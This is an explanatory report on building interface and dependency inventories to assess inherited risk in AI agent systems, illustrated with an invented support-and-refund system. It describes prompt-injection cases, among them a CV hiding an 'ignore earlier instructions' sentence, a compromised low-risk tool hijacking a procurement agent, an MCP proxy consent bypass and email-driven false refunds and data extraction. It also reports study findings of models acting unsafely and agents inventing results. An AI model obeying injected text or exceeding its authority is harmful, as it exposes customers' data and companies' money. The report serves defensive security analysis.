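# Interface and dependency inventories for assessing inherited risk in AI systems

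## How an AI component takes on risk from its connections

An interface and dependency inventory is a maintained record of an AI system's components, the permissions they hold, what they need to work, and the interfaces between them. A component is any part that someone could replace or compromise separately, such as a model, a database or an outside service. An interface is a point where components exchange data or commands, such as a mailbox, a shared file or an API (a set of calls that one program offers to others). Security teams use the inventory to see inherited risk, which is the part of a component's risk that comes from what it can reach, what can influence it and what it relies on.

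Ordinary software also inherits risk from its connections, and engineers wrote about this problem decades before language models existed. Language models make it worse because they accept free text from strangers and cannot reliably distinguish instructions from the material they are supposed to process.

### The same model in a chat window and at a mailbox

A model that answers questions in a closed chat window only takes in text and returns text. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 128 papers on the security of AI agents, places this kind of chatbot at the bottom of its scale, with no outside data, sensitive data, tools or memory. An attacker can target little besides the user's input and the model's parameters. There is still some risk. Google's *Focus on Agents*, an extension of the company's risk map for AI, points out that models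 can reproduce private text from their training data and that application logs may store confidential material users paste in. But a wrong answer changes nothing elsewhere until a person reads it and acts on it.

Connecting the model to a company's support mailbox does not change the model, but it lets anyone who knows the address send it text. If the model can also read the customer database, a bad reply might contain somebody else's home address. If it can send mail and change records, its mistakes take effect before any employee has seen them. The system is then an agent, a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools.

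Kim and colleagues treat these steps as movement along separate dimensions. Trust in the input falls as the agent goes from using no external data to using arbitrary external data. Access ranges from no sensitive data to arbitrary sensitive data, and actions range from replying, through looking things up, to executing changes. The other dimensions are workflow, memory, tools and the user interface. More flexibility along any dimension generally creates more places to attack, but the scale only ranks designs and does not quantify the risk at any level. Google goes further and calls the severity of a rogue (unintended) action "directly proportional" to the agent's capabilities, though the page gives no measurement of that proportion. It is still hard to dispute that severity rises with capability, since removing an agent's ability to issue refunds, for example, also prevents it from issuing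 them wrongly.

Connections can also make a component safer, so someone who examines only the model will miss protections as well as dangers. In *EAM Diagrams*, Schnitzer, Hapfelmeier and Zillner argue that many risks start in a model but that their impact depends on the whole system around it. In their example, platform edge doors at stations make people far less likely to end up in front of a driverless train, so the same software error does less harm. An employee who approves each refund might similarly limit the harm from a billing agent's errors.

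### What it can affect, what can influence it, what it relies on

"Connected to" is too loose a phrase for assessing any of this, because it covers three different relations.

A component can *affect* the systems it can change and the data it can disclose. The extent depends on its effective permissions, which are everything its identity can do through its roles, groups, tokens and delegated rights combined. In May 2026 six cyber security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published joint guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. Its examples of excessive permissions are a calendar bot that can see everybody's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking, and an email assistant that can write to any inbox. A component's blast radius is the set of systems and data that could be harmed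 if the component fails or an attacker compromises it.

*Influence* runs the other way, into the agent from incoming mail, retrieved documents, stored memory and messages from other agents. Google warns that malicious data in an agent's memory can keep causing trouble in later sessions. Tools also influence the agent, though this is easy to overlook because the agent acts through them. The result of every tool call comes back to the model, and the six agencies note that it can contain arbitrary instructions. They add that agents more often choose tools with persuasive descriptions. False data can influence an agent even without instructions, and Kim and colleagues list it as a separate attack. For example, an attacker may put a false value in a sensitive financial field. The agent then does its assigned job with the wrong figure.

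Finally, a component *relies on* its dependencies, which are the things it needs to work, whether or not it has permission to change them. An agent that depends on a separate model to screen its output for safety inherits that model's weaknesses. A dependency can cause harm without an attack. In one of the agencies' scenarios, a small flaw in how several agents coordinate makes them replan repeatedly. The extra tool calls strain the system, parts of it fail, and the agents start inventing results that other agents downstream accept as true.

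One interface often carries more than one relation. An agent that looks up a customer record could disclose it, could be misled by text someone typed into it, and may be unable to answer when the database is down. Distinguishing these relations is still useful because controls affect them differently. Removing the agent's right to edit records limits what it can affect but doesn't reduce the influence of mail from strangers. Filtering incoming mail reduces that influence but leaves what the agent can affect largely unchanged, and neither control helps during an outage.

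An outside attacker can do deliberate harm only if an access path connects an entry point to an asset. An entry point is a place where an outsider or a compromised supplier can put content or commands into the system. An asset is a system or body of data whose loss, disclosure or alteration would do harm. An access path is a chain of interfaces and permissions through which one component can influence another or obtain its data.

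### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

Prompt injection occurs when a model treats text in the material it reads as instructions. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C describes a recruiter's system that asks a model to score CVs. A candidate with no access to the system hides a sentence in the CV telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions and approve the application, and the model approves it. This is called indirect prompt injection, and it is the form that matters most for an agent that reads mail.

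In December 2025, David C, a technical director at the United Kingdom's National Cyber Security Centre, wrote about prompt injection because he kept meeting security professionals who mistook it for a new version of an old bug, SQL injection. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Programmers can fix this with parameterised queries, which keep the user's text separate so that the database never interprets it as a command. Language models lack this separation because they receive instructions and data as one sequence of tokens (fragments of text), from which they predict the next token. Developers can make attacks harder by training models to prioritise the developers' instructions or by marking outside text as data, but David C thinks there is "a good chance" that no complete fix will ever come. He bases this on how the models work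 rather than on measurements, but it is still reasonable to design systems on the assumption that some injections will succeed, and to examine what would happen when they do.

This is an old problem, known as the confused deputy. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) recounts what Hardy calls a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The engineers also wanted statistics on how people used the programming language, so they gave the compiler permission to write files in its own directory, which also held the company's billing records. A customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the destination for the debugging output. Because the compiler had permission to write in that directory, the operating system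 let it overwrite the billing records.

The customer had no right to touch that file, but the compiler had one and used it on the customer's behalf. Hardy traces the fault to the compiler having authority from two sources, the customer and the licence, with no way to keep them apart. The output code was correct when the programmers wrote it and became wrong when somebody later added the licence. When the permission changed, a reviewer would have had to check every situation in which the compiler wrote a file to catch the error, and Hardy doubts that even this would have made the remedy clear.

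Norm Hardy's remedy for the confused deputy problem was the capability, a single reference that both identifies a file and authorises its use. The customer gives the compiler a capability for the output file, the compiler keeps another for its statistics file, and neither gives access to the other's file. This works because the compiler's code specifies which capability to use for each task. A language model, however, chooses its actions after reading text from its operator mixed with text from strangers, which is why David C calls it an "inherently confusable deputy". Capabilities would still limit what an agent can access, but they would not establish whose wishes a sentence in an email expresses.

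So he estimates an injection's impact by its worst case, which is whatever an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. He also passes on a rule from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. Taken literally, the rule would keep a support assistant from doing most of its job, which is looking things up in the customer database. Strangers may not browse that database, so an assistant that reads their mail could not either. Companies will presumably make exceptions, and then they need to know exactly what those exceptions are.

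### Permissions, tokens and MCP servers

The principle of least privilege is that an identity should hold only the permissions its task requires. It goes back to Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 tutorial, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, and applies to programs as much as to people. Google treats it as an upper limit on an agent's permissions, and wants those in use at any moment to be narrower still, depending on what the user has asked for.

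Much of an agent's authority comes in the form of tokens. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) defines the standard by which an outside application obtains limited access to an online service on a user's behalf. When an employee approves the request, the application receives an OAuth token, a credential that works only within stated scopes, such as "read calendar", so the employee doesn't have to hand over a password. The outside application holds the token, so the employee's security then depends partly on the application's security.

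Agents increasingly get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting AI applications to data and services. An MCP server is a program that offers tools or data to an agent through this protocol. Model Context Protocol's *What is MCP?* describes an assistant that reads meeting notes through one server and schedules the follow-ups through another. Software companies, Anthropic's developers and open-source volunteers all write these servers. Many applications can reuse a single server, which saves work but also means that an organisation can quickly come to depend on a program written by someone it doesn't know.

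Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* shows how connections add risk. A server that runs on the user's own machine has the same privileges as the application that launched it, unless somebody confines it. If a token has scopes for all files, databases and administrative functions, anyone who steals it gains access to all of them, and revoking it interrupts every task that uses it. The document recommends starting with a few low-risk scopes and requesting more when an operation needs them. Yet the protocol also directs an application to request every scope on the server's published list when the server's first challenge names none. The rationale is that a general-purpose application can't judge which scopes it needs, and that the authorisation service and the user can narrow the request. An agent's privileges may therefore depend on how carefully the server's author wrote that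 list and the user read the consent screen.

An attacker can sometimes gain access to a service without the user seeing a consent screen. An MCP proxy server connects many applications to one outside service, and may present the same identity to that service for all of them. When a user first approves access, the service stores a cookie in the browser as a record. An attacker can then register a new application with the proxy and send the user a link. When the user opens it, the service finds the cookie and skips the consent screen. The authorisation code goes to the attacker, who can now use the service as that user. This is the same problem as with Hardy's compiler, with a consent cookie in place of the licence. The protocol's maintainers require proxies to ask for consent separately for each application, which prevents this attack.

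### A minor tool with major privileges

The agencies combine these factors in a procurement scenario. An organisation deploys an agent to approve purchases and correspond with vendors. To avoid friction, it grants the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contract files, and reviews those permissions only once, at deployment. Other agents gradually come to rely on the procurement agent's output and trust its actions. An attacker then compromises a low-risk tool in the agent's workflow and sends crafted requests to gain use of the agent's privileges. The attacker changes contracts and approves payments without triggering alerts, because the logs record a trusted agent taking the kinds of actions it is allowed to take.

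The scenario is illustrative, so it can't show how often such breaches happen, and it gives little detail about the technical step from the tool to the agent. It does show why "low-risk" was the wrong label. Whoever assigned the label must have considered only what the tool could do by itself, which did not include approving payments. The tool was dangerous because it could influence an agent that was able to approve them.

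Under the heading "Inherited risks of LLMs", the agencies discuss the weaknesses that an agent takes over from the language model at its core. Their example is a phishing email that induces a mail-monitoring agent to download malware. They class the procurement scenario as a privilege risk, not an inherited one. From here on, this report uses "inherited risk" in a wider sense that covers both. An agent relies on its model, so the agent's inherited risk includes the model's weaknesses as well as risks from tools, data, suppliers and other agents.

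### The example system: support mail and refunds

The example throughout is a small, invented customer-support system. It resembles another of the agencies' scenarios, in which an attacker gets into a third-party scheduling component, abuses a support agent's access to accounts, and moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds.

An AI support agent reads a mailbox that anyone outside the company can write to. It looks up the sender in the customer database, sends a reply, and writes a ticket if more work is needed. It books customer appointments through an outside scheduling vendor that holds an OAuth token for the staff calendars. A second agent, which handles billing, reads the tickets and can issue refunds in the payment system.

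| Component | Can affect | Can be influenced by | Relies on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support assistant | Replies to customers, tickets, bookings; can disclose customer data | Anyone who writes to the mailbox; text in customer records; the vendor's responses | Its language model, the mailbox, the customer database, the ticket system, the vendor |
| Scheduling vendor | Staff calendars | The assistant's booking requests; the vendor's own staff and suppliers | The OAuth token, the calendar service |
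| Billing agent | Refunds in the payment system | Text in the tickets | Its language model, the ticket system, the payment system |

The table lists only direct connections. The mailbox and the vendor are entry points, and the customer database, the calendars and the payment system are assets. The billing agent has no access to the mailbox, but it receives tickets that the support assistant writes after reading strangers' mail. A reviewer who checked only the billing agent's settings would see an internal ticket queue and a payment system. Reviewers can trace such chains by eye when there are three components, but they need a formal model for larger systems.

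## Formal models of access paths

The simplest formal model of a system like this one is a directed graph, which is a set of points joined by arrows. Each component is a point, and each permission is an arrow drawn in the direction that content can travel. Permission to write gives an arrow from the writer to the thing it writes to. Permission to read gives an arrow from the thing read to the reader, even though the reader starts the exchange, because the reader takes in the content and may be misled by it.

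The support system gives eleven arrows:

| Permission or connection | Arrow |
|---|---|
| Anyone may write to the support address | outside sender → mailbox |
| The assistant reads the mailbox | mailbox → assistant |
| The assistant looks up customer records | customer database → assistant |
| The assistant sends replies | assistant → outside sender |
| The assistant writes tickets | assistant → tickets |
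| The billing agent reads tickets | tickets → billing agent |
| The billing agent issues refunds | billing agent → payment system |
| The assistant sends booking requests | assistant → vendor |
| The vendor answers them | vendor → assistant |
| The vendor's token writes to the calendars | vendor → calendars |
| The vendor's token reads the calendars | calendars → vendor |

The last row is an assumption. A booking service would need to read the calendars to find free times.

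Breadth-first search finds everything an outsider can influence. It starts with a set that contains only the outside sender, adds every component that an arrow from the set leads to, and repeats until a round adds nothing new. The first round adds the mailbox, the second adds the assistant, the third adds the tickets and the vendor, the fourth adds the billing agent and the calendars, and the fifth adds the payment system. The search follows each arrow only once, so a computer can run it on very large graphs.

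The customer database never enters the set because no arrow leads into it. This is correct for attacks that alter customer records, since the assistant has no permission to change them, but an attacker may only want to read them.

### Altering an asset and extracting its data

To alter an asset, an attacker needs a path from an entry point to the asset. Deliberate extraction takes two paths. The first runs from an entry point to a component that can read the asset, so the attacker can steer what it looks up. The second runs from the asset back to the attacker. If only the second path exists, data may still escape by accident, but the attacker can't choose which data.

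Two entry points and three assets make six pairs. The table shows the path for altering each asset and the path for extracting its data.

| Entry point | Asset | Altering | Extraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside sender | Customer database | None | database → assistant → sender |
| Outside sender | Payment system | sender → mailbox → assistant → tickets → billing agent → payment system | None |
| Outside sender | Calendars | sender → mailbox → assistant → vendor → calendars | calendars → vendor → assistant → sender |
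| Vendor | Customer database | None | database → assistant → vendor |
| Vendor | Payment system | vendor → assistant → tickets → billing agent → payment system | None |
| Vendor | Calendars | vendor → calendars | calendars → vendor |

In all six pairs, the attacker can reach the asset in some way. A stranger's email might cause the assistant to look up another customer and put that person's address in the reply. A compromised vendor could do much the same by hiding instructions in its answer to a booking request and collecting the customer's details from the next request. A stranger can also fill the calendars with false appointments through a vendor that is working normally, and may learn when staff are away if the vendor's answers contain more than free times. A compromised vendor can reach the calendars without going through any AI component, because it holds the token.

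A permission review would be most likely to miss the payment paths, because the assistant has no permission on the payment system. But the assistant can write a ticket stating that the company owes somebody a refund, and the billing agent may then pay it.

Suppose the company cuts the link from the tickets to the billing agent and has its staff enter refund requests instead. This removes both payment pairs and leaves four others. All the extraction paths remain, because none ran through the tickets. Cutting the link from the mailbox to the assistant would remove three pairs, but it would also end the support service. The number of pairs a cut removes is therefore a poor way to rank fixes.

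New permissions can also create paths. For example, the company might let the billing agent read payment records and note each refund's outcome on the ticket. Later, someone might let the assistant read tickets so it can answer customers' questions about their refunds. Each change is reasonable, but together they let payment data reach an outside sender.

### When permissions can change

The search above uses a snapshot of the permissions, but permissions change as owners share files and administrators approve new applications, and some agents can start other agents. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, asked whether an algorithm could use the current permissions and the rules for changing them to determine if a given right could ever appear somewhere new. They called this the safety question.

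The model is an access matrix, a table with a row for every active party, such as a running program, and a column for everything it might act on. Each cell lists the rights the party holds over that thing, such as read, write or own. A fixed set of commands changes the table. Each command checks that certain rights are present and then takes a series of simple steps, each of which adds or deletes a right, or creates or destroys a party or an object. For example, one command lets the owner of a file give another party the right to read it. A right leaks when a command enters it in a cell that did not already contain it.

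Harrison and colleagues proved that the safety question is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer it correctly for every system of this kind. Their proof makes the matrix imitate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols on an endless tape:

- Each square of the tape becomes a party in the matrix. Each party owns the next one, which keeps the squares in order.
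- The symbol on a square becomes a right that the party holds over itself. The machine's current state becomes another such right, held by the party for the square that the machine is reading.
- A command carries out each move by deleting the old rights and entering new ones. When the machine runs past the last square, a command creates a new party.

The right that stands for the machine's final state leaks exactly when the machine reaches that state. No algorithm can determine, for every Turing machine, whether it will reach its final state, so no algorithm can answer the safety question either.

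The theorem rules out a single method for deciding whether any given system is safe, but Harrison and colleagues point out that a particular system might still be proved safe. They also found that an algorithm exists if no command creates new parties or objects, although the problem is then complete for polynomial space, so the worst cases probably take impractically long to compute. An algorithm also exists if every command performs a single step. Few real systems meet this second condition, since even creating a file takes one step to create it and another to record its owner.

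Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, later found two errors in the 1976 paper. The proof for single-step commands assumed that deletions make no difference, but they can, because under the paper's definition a right also leaks when one command deletes it and another puts it back. The other error concerned whether a right can leak to a particular object, which needed a separate proof. Tripunitara and Li supplied both proofs, and the main result still stands.

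The safety analysis of an AI system depends heavily on which components can change permissions. Harrison and colleagues recommend removing trusted parties from the matrix before asking the safety question, because an owner can always give a right away, which would make the answer trivially "unsafe". An agent that can share files or register new tools is a poor candidate for that exemption, since a stranger might persuade it by email to use those powers. If agents can neither grant rights nor create other agents, only the staff can change the matrix, and they can rerun the path search after each change.

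*SoK* (Shi, Du and colleagues, 2025), a survey of research on agent security, gives a similar proof about an agent's behaviour. In the proof, an agent is told to simulate a Turing machine and delete the root directory if the machine halts. A tool that could always predict whether an agent would attempt a forbidden action would solve the halting problem, so no such tool can exist. The survey concludes that static access control is "structurally incapable" of governing agents.

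Their theorem doesn't support a conclusion that strong. An operating system can refuse a deletion without having predicted it. Actions it allows are harder for it to handle. Shi and colleagues give a good example of an agent that may use its permission to read email to summarise meeting notes or to collect password-reset links.

### Rights and information

Some restricted models avoid the undecidability problem. According to the textbook chapter *Foundational Results*, Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented a system in 1976 for which a program can decide security in time proportional to the system's size. Their work belongs to a family called take-grant models.

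In *Applying the Take-Grant Protection Model*, Bishop describes take-grant models as graphs whose arrows are labeled with the rights read, write, take and grant. Each arrow runs from the holder of a right to the thing the right covers. A party with a take right over a component can acquire any right that component holds, and a party with a grant right over a component can give it rights of its own. Parties can also create new components and give up rights. Because these four rules are fixed in advance, a program can check whether a party could ever acquire a right over something by looking for paths of a certain form. The fixed rules are also a limitation, since Bishop found that some security policies need modified ones.

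Four more rules describe how information can move without changing anyone's rights. Under the "post" rule, if one party can write to a component and another can read it, information can travel from the writer to the reader. Under the "pass" rule, a party that can read one component and write to another can carry information from the first to the second. The support assistant does this when it copies a customer record into an email. The outside sender learns what the record contains without acquiring the right to read the database, so a search for leaked rights would miss the disclosure.

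The refund path does not leak any rights either. Information travels from the sender to the billing agent, which then uses its own right to issue refunds. This is another case of the confused deputy. An analyst therefore needs the information rules to find threats to payments as well as secrets.

Another way to control these flows is to classify the information. Denning's *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* arranges security classes in a lattice, an ordering in which, for any two classes, there is a lowest class at least as high as both. Information may move only to an equal or higher class. If the company classifies opening hours as public and home addresses as private, a reply that draws on both is private, and the assistant may not send it to a stranger.

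This is difficult to apply to a language model, because any text in the model's context might affect any part of its reply. A cautious system would have to give each reply the strictest class of any text the model had read. After reading the customer database, the assistant could send very little to anyone.

### Attack graphs

The arrows so far show only that content can travel between two components. Attack graphs also include the conditions that an attack needs. Jha, Sheyner and Wing, in *Two Formal Analyses of Attack Graphs*, define an attack graph as a compact representation of all paths that end with an intruder reaching a goal. A point commonly represents the state of the whole system, such as "the attacker controls the vendor and the assistant has read its message". An arrow represents a step the attacker can take once certain conditions hold.

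Security teams used to draw these graphs by hand. In *Automated Generation and Analysis of Attack Graphs*, Sheyner, Haines and colleagues (2002) considered this impractical for graphs with more than about a hundred points. They instead used a model checker, a program that explores the states a system can enter and looks for violations of a stated rule. The analyst states the rule that the intruder never reaches the goal, and the violations make up the attack graph. Sheyner and colleagues tested their tools on a small network with a firewall and an intrusion detection system.

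Attack graphs can still grow large when they are generated automatically. Ammann, Wijesekera and Kaushik (2002), in *Scalable, Graph-Based Network Vulnerability Analysis*, start from the observation that attack graphs easily become far too large. If each component can be either sound or compromised, the eight components of the support system have 256 possible combinations of states, and thirty components have more than a billion.

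An attack graph can also help a company choose its defences. *Two Formal Analyses of Attack Graphs* proves that finding the smallest set of measures that blocks every attack is equivalent to the minimum hitting set problem, which has no known fast exact method. The paper offers an approximate method with a proven bound on its error. Even so, a company may not want the smallest set. In the support system, revoking the vendor's token, ending database lookups and cutting the ticket link would block all six pairs, but the assistant could then do very little.

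### Least autonomy

A path search treats all paths alike, whether they join two folders in one department or connect customer support to the company's money. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) proposes a way to tell them apart. It argues that least privilege is still necessary, but that checking permissions one at a time misses what agents can do by influencing each other.

Parisel starts by arranging the company's resources in a tree. The company is the root at depth 0, its divisions are at depth 1, and individual resources are further down. For any two resources, he finds their lowest common ancestor, which is the deepest point in the tree that sits above both. If D is the depth of that ancestor, the distance between the resources is

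2^−(2D+1)

Resources that meet only at the root are 1/2 apart, and those that meet one level down are 1/8 apart. Each further level divides the distance by four. The distance from a resource to itself is zero.

He then multiplies the distance by a sensitivity factor between 1 and 2. The factor depends on whether confidentiality or integrity is at stake, and on whether the resource carries a gatekeeping label, an access label or neither. Labels accumulate from the root down to each resource, and the calculation uses the higher of the two resources' factors.

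| Depth of lowest common ancestor | Factor 1 | Factor 1.75 | Factor 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (root) | 0.500 | 0.875 | 1.000 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.219 | 0.250 |
| 2 | 0.031 | 0.055 | 0.063 |
| 3 | 0.008 | 0.014 | 0.016 |

The sensitivity factor can at most double a distance, while each level changes it fourfold, so sensitivity never outweighs position in the tree. The most sensitive pair that meets one level down scores 0.25, half the score of the least sensitive pair that meets at the root. Parisel calls the result a "compositional blast radius". It is a number for a pair of actions, unlike the blast radius defined earlier.

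Parisel then builds a graph of agents. Two agents "meet" if one can write to a resource the other reads, or if they can communicate directly. Parisel treats direct communication as running both ways, because a reply or a returned file can influence the agent that delegated the task. When agents meet through a shared resource, he takes the largest distance between anything the first agent can write and anything the second can read. When they communicate directly, he considers all the actions of both agents. He draws an arrow if the result is at or above a threshold the company chooses.

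An agent's "effective autonomy" then consists of its own actions plus those of every agent it can reach along the arrows. A system satisfies least autonomy if it meets three conditions:

- No agent's effective autonomy contains two actions further apart than a set limit.
- The company has explicitly allowed every arrow.
- No pair of agents can combine their powers in certain dangerous ways. One such case is an agent that can influence whoever approves its requests.

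Parisel illustrates this with ten invented agents and eighteen resources. He sets the limit for a single agent at 0.5 and the threshold at 0.21875, the exact distance between sensitive resources in Finance and Engineering. In one case, one agent requests a release and writes its evidence to a queue, and another reads the queue and decides. Each agent stays within its limit, but the model flags the pair because the requester can influence the decision.

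This finding depends on whether a score equal to the threshold counts. Three of the four arrows in the example score exactly 0.21875, which is the threshold. Parisel's formal definition includes such scores, but an earlier passage in the paper requires scores above the threshold. Under that stricter reading, only one arrow would remain, and both dangerous combinations in the example would disappear.

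The support system exposes a larger gap, because the formula counts only what the billing agent *reads*, not its power to issue refunds. Suppose that outgoing mail, booking requests, tickets and the customer database all belong to customer service, the payment system belongs to finance, and every pair has a factor of 1.75. The assistant writes tickets and the billing agent reads them, so the two agents meet. If the billing agent reads only tickets, the score is 0.219, the distance between the assistant's outgoing mail and the tickets. Permission to read payment records would raise the score to 0.875. With a threshold of 0.5, the model would include the arrow only if the billing agent had that permission, although a stranger might obtain a refund either way.

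The billing agent would still violate Parisel's limit on single agents, since it reads tickets in one division and pays out money in another. But it would violate the limit even if only trusted staff wrote the tickets, so the violation would not show that the assistant's influence is the problem. An analyst can capture that influence by recording the ticket queue as direct communication between the agents, because the formula for direct communication includes refunds.

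The calculation takes little computing time. For n agents with at most m actions each, it compares at most n(n−1)m² pairs of actions, or about 25 million for a hundred agents with fifty actions each. Classifying every resource and agreeing on the tree would probably take much longer.

### Counting the components within reach

A much simpler measure is the share of components that an attacker can influence. *MemSentry* (Roy and Basu, 2026) uses it in a system that decides which new entries to accept into an agent's memory. Its "attack radius" is the fraction of all components that an entry affects, directly or further downstream.

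The support system has eight components, not counting the outside sender. A stranger's email can influence seven of them, or 88%. Cutting the link from the tickets to the billing agent reduces this to five, or 63%. The calculation needs no tree, sensitivity factors or threshold, and a manager can easily understand it.

The 88% share can mislead, too. The seven components it counts exclude only the customer database, whose contents a stranger can extract but not alter. It gives the calendars the same weight as the payment system. It also depends on where the analyst draws the system's boundary. Adding twelve unrelated components would reduce it to 35% without removing any paths.

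Roy and Basu partly address the equal weighting with another measure, "access risk". This is the share of affected components, weighted by importance, that the person behind the entry has no authority over, though somebody still has to choose the weights.

Their experiment provides little evidence about either measure. They used a random graph of 20 assets and 1,000 scenarios written by GPT-4, and report that the system caught every attack from an unverified outside source. But one of the system's rules quarantines everything from such sources, regardless of the graph.

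### From a possible path to an actual risk

A path shows that an attack is possible, but not how likely it is. The method in *Two Formal Analyses of Attack Graphs* can compute an intruder's chance of success, but only after the analyst supplies the likelihood of each attack. For prompt injection, these likelihoods are hard to estimate. Suppose an email misleads the assistant one time in ten, and the resulting ticket misleads the billing agent one time in ten. Multiplying the two gives a one in a hundred chance of success, but this assumes that the agents fail independently. If both run on the same language model, wording that misleads one may well mislead the other. Sending a thousand emails would also raise the attacker's chance of succeeding at least once.

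Whether an agent acts safely also depends on the circumstances of its task, even when its permissions stay the same. In *AURA-Eval*, Shang, Androna and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models on scenarios based on 157 records of agents using tools. They changed one circumstance at a time and kept the user's goal and the available tools as similar as possible. When they removed the opportunity to review an action before it took effect, 52.3% of previously safe cases became unsafe. Leading commercial models acted unsafely in 5–7% of cases when they had a safe way to do what the user asked, and in 27–40% when they had none.

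These were written scenarios in which the models proposed only their next step, and a panel of language models judged most of the answers, so the percentages don't predict accident rates. They do show that two systems with the same tools can differ greatly in risk. An analyst could add a review step to the graph as a separate component, but a list of the agent's permissions would not include it.

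A static graph also omits the order and timing of events. The billing agent might process tickets only after a supervisor has closed them, or the vendor's token might expire before anyone can use it, but the graph would show the same arrows without these limits. Parisel acknowledges that his model does not represent time, conditional approvals or delays in revoking access, and that it can therefore overestimate or underestimate risk. The model also assigns no distance between reading a resource and deleting it, because both actions concern the same resource.

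The numbers in such a model are largely policy choices. If the company moved its payment system from finance to customer service, the distance between payments and tickets would fall from 0.875 to 0.219, although a false refund would cost just as much. Parisel leaves the company to choose and document the threshold, and leaves calibrating it and checking the accuracy of the results to future work. Until somebody tests the model on real systems, its scores are better for deciding which connections to review first than for declaring any of them safe.

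Reachability requires fewer judgements, but it depends on a complete list of connections. A reviewer can check a reported path and discard it if it doesn't exist, but a missing connection is harder to notice. If the company had left the ticket queue out of its records, the search would have found no path to the payment system, and nobody would have had a reason to look for one.

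## What an inventory records and how to build one

A path search misses unrecorded connections, so an inventory should be complete enough for a reviewer to infer that anything unlisted is absent from the system. *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), by the United States Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and 17 partner organisations, sets this standard for ordinary software. An SBOM is a machine-readable list of a piece of software's components and their relations. If a company's SBOM doesn't list a component, the company should be able to conclude that a flaw reported in that component doesn't affect its software. An inventory of an AI system will rarely be that complete, so it also needs to show where its gaps are.

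Building one takes eight steps:

1. Set the boundary of the system.
2. Collect connections from several sources with different blind spots.
3. Work out the effective permissions of every identity.
4. Record each direction of every interface separately.
5. Link the records into a graph.
6. Give every record an owner.
7. Compare the records with what is running.
8. Update them whenever a model, tool or scope changes.

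No published standard sets out exactly this sequence, but most steps have a counterpart in the guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies, or in the specifications for software inventories.

### The boundary and the sources

The team can set the inventory's boundary by starting from each agent and adding everything the agent can affect, everything that can influence it and everything it relies on. The team then repeats this for each added component, stopping where the company can no longer see or change anything. It records whatever lies at that point as a single external entry. The scheduling vendor, for example, is one entry, although it has its own servers, staff and suppliers.

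In the support system, this rule adds the language model that each agent relies on, which the earlier graph left out. If an outside supplier hosts the assistant's model, that supplier receives every email and customer record the assistant processes, and the assistant acts on the text that comes back. The supplier is then a third entry point, along with the mailbox and the vendor. If both agents use the same model, the inventory also shows that one outage would stop both.

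No single source lists every connection, and a second source helps only if its gaps lie elsewhere.

| Source | What it lists | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Code and configuration | Tools, MCP servers and data stores that developers gave the agent | Applications that employees approved themselves; tools that the agent loads while running |
| The login service's list of OAuth grants | Outside applications, their scopes and who approved them | Keys that somebody pasted into a settings page; services with their own logins |
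| Cloud permissions | The roles and groups of each account | Rights inside outside services; whether anyone uses a right |
| Network logs | Connections in use, including undocumented ones | Dormant connections; traffic inside one provider's platform |
| Contracts and invoices | Suppliers and sometimes their subcontractors | Free tools; most technical details |

The assistant's configuration shows that it calls the scheduling vendor. The list of OAuth grants shows that the vendor can also write to the staff calendars, which the configuration omits because the vendor contacts the calendar service directly, without using the company's own code. The grant list does not show the ticket link, and each agent's configuration contains only half of that connection. Contracts are worth checking because they may name a subcontractor that no technical source would reveal. European Union rules already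 require financial firms to keep a register of their technology contracts. None of these sources would reveal an employee who copies refund requests from tickets into the payment system by hand, so somebody also has to ask the staff.

The overlap between two sources gives a rough estimate of how many connections are still missing. Suppose the configuration lists 20 connections, the network logs list 15, and 12 appear in both. The logs then contain 12 of the 20 configured connections, or 60%. If they also contain 60% of all connections, the total is 15 ÷ 0.6 = 25. The two sources together list 23, so about two connections are missing from both. Ecologists estimate animal populations in the same way. The method assumes that the gaps in the two sources are independent, and its estimate will be too low if the same connections tend to be missing from both. For example, a tool that an employee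 runs on a personal laptop at home may appear in neither.

### Effective permissions and directions

For an ordinary account, the effective permissions are all the rights it gets from its roles and groups, minus any explicit prohibitions. An OAuth token that acts for a user can usually do only what its scopes and the user's own rights both allow:

effective permissions of the token = scopes of the token ∩ permissions of the user

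The same scope can therefore give a vendor different amounts of access, depending on the permissions of the person who approved it. Suppose the vendor's token has the scope "read and write calendars". If a receptionist who can edit only her own calendar approved it, the vendor can reach one calendar. If an office manager who can edit all 40 employees' calendars approved it, the vendor can reach all 40. If somebody later adds the office manager to a group that manages the directors' calendars, the vendor gains access to those too, but the entry in the grant list looks the same. Some services also issue tokens that act for the application itself, in which case only the scopes limit what the application can do.

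A permission may also keep working after it has been revoked. In the agencies' customer-support scenario, the agent relies on cached authorisation decisions, so an attacker who controls the scheduling component can use account functions that should need a fresh check each time. How often the system checks a permission is therefore worth recording, along with the permission itself.

The inventory should also mark every identity that can grant rights, create accounts or register tools, because the path search should be rerun after each of these changes. The agencies advise against letting agents change their own privileges. They also want any delegation between agents to have an expiry time and a recorded chain of grants, which would let a reviewer trace where an agent's authority came from.

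Each direction of an interface needs its own entry because the two directions carry different content. A booking request takes a customer's name and phone number out of the company, and the vendor's answer brings in text that the assistant will read. Network logs can mislead here because they show which side opened a connection, not which way the content travelled.

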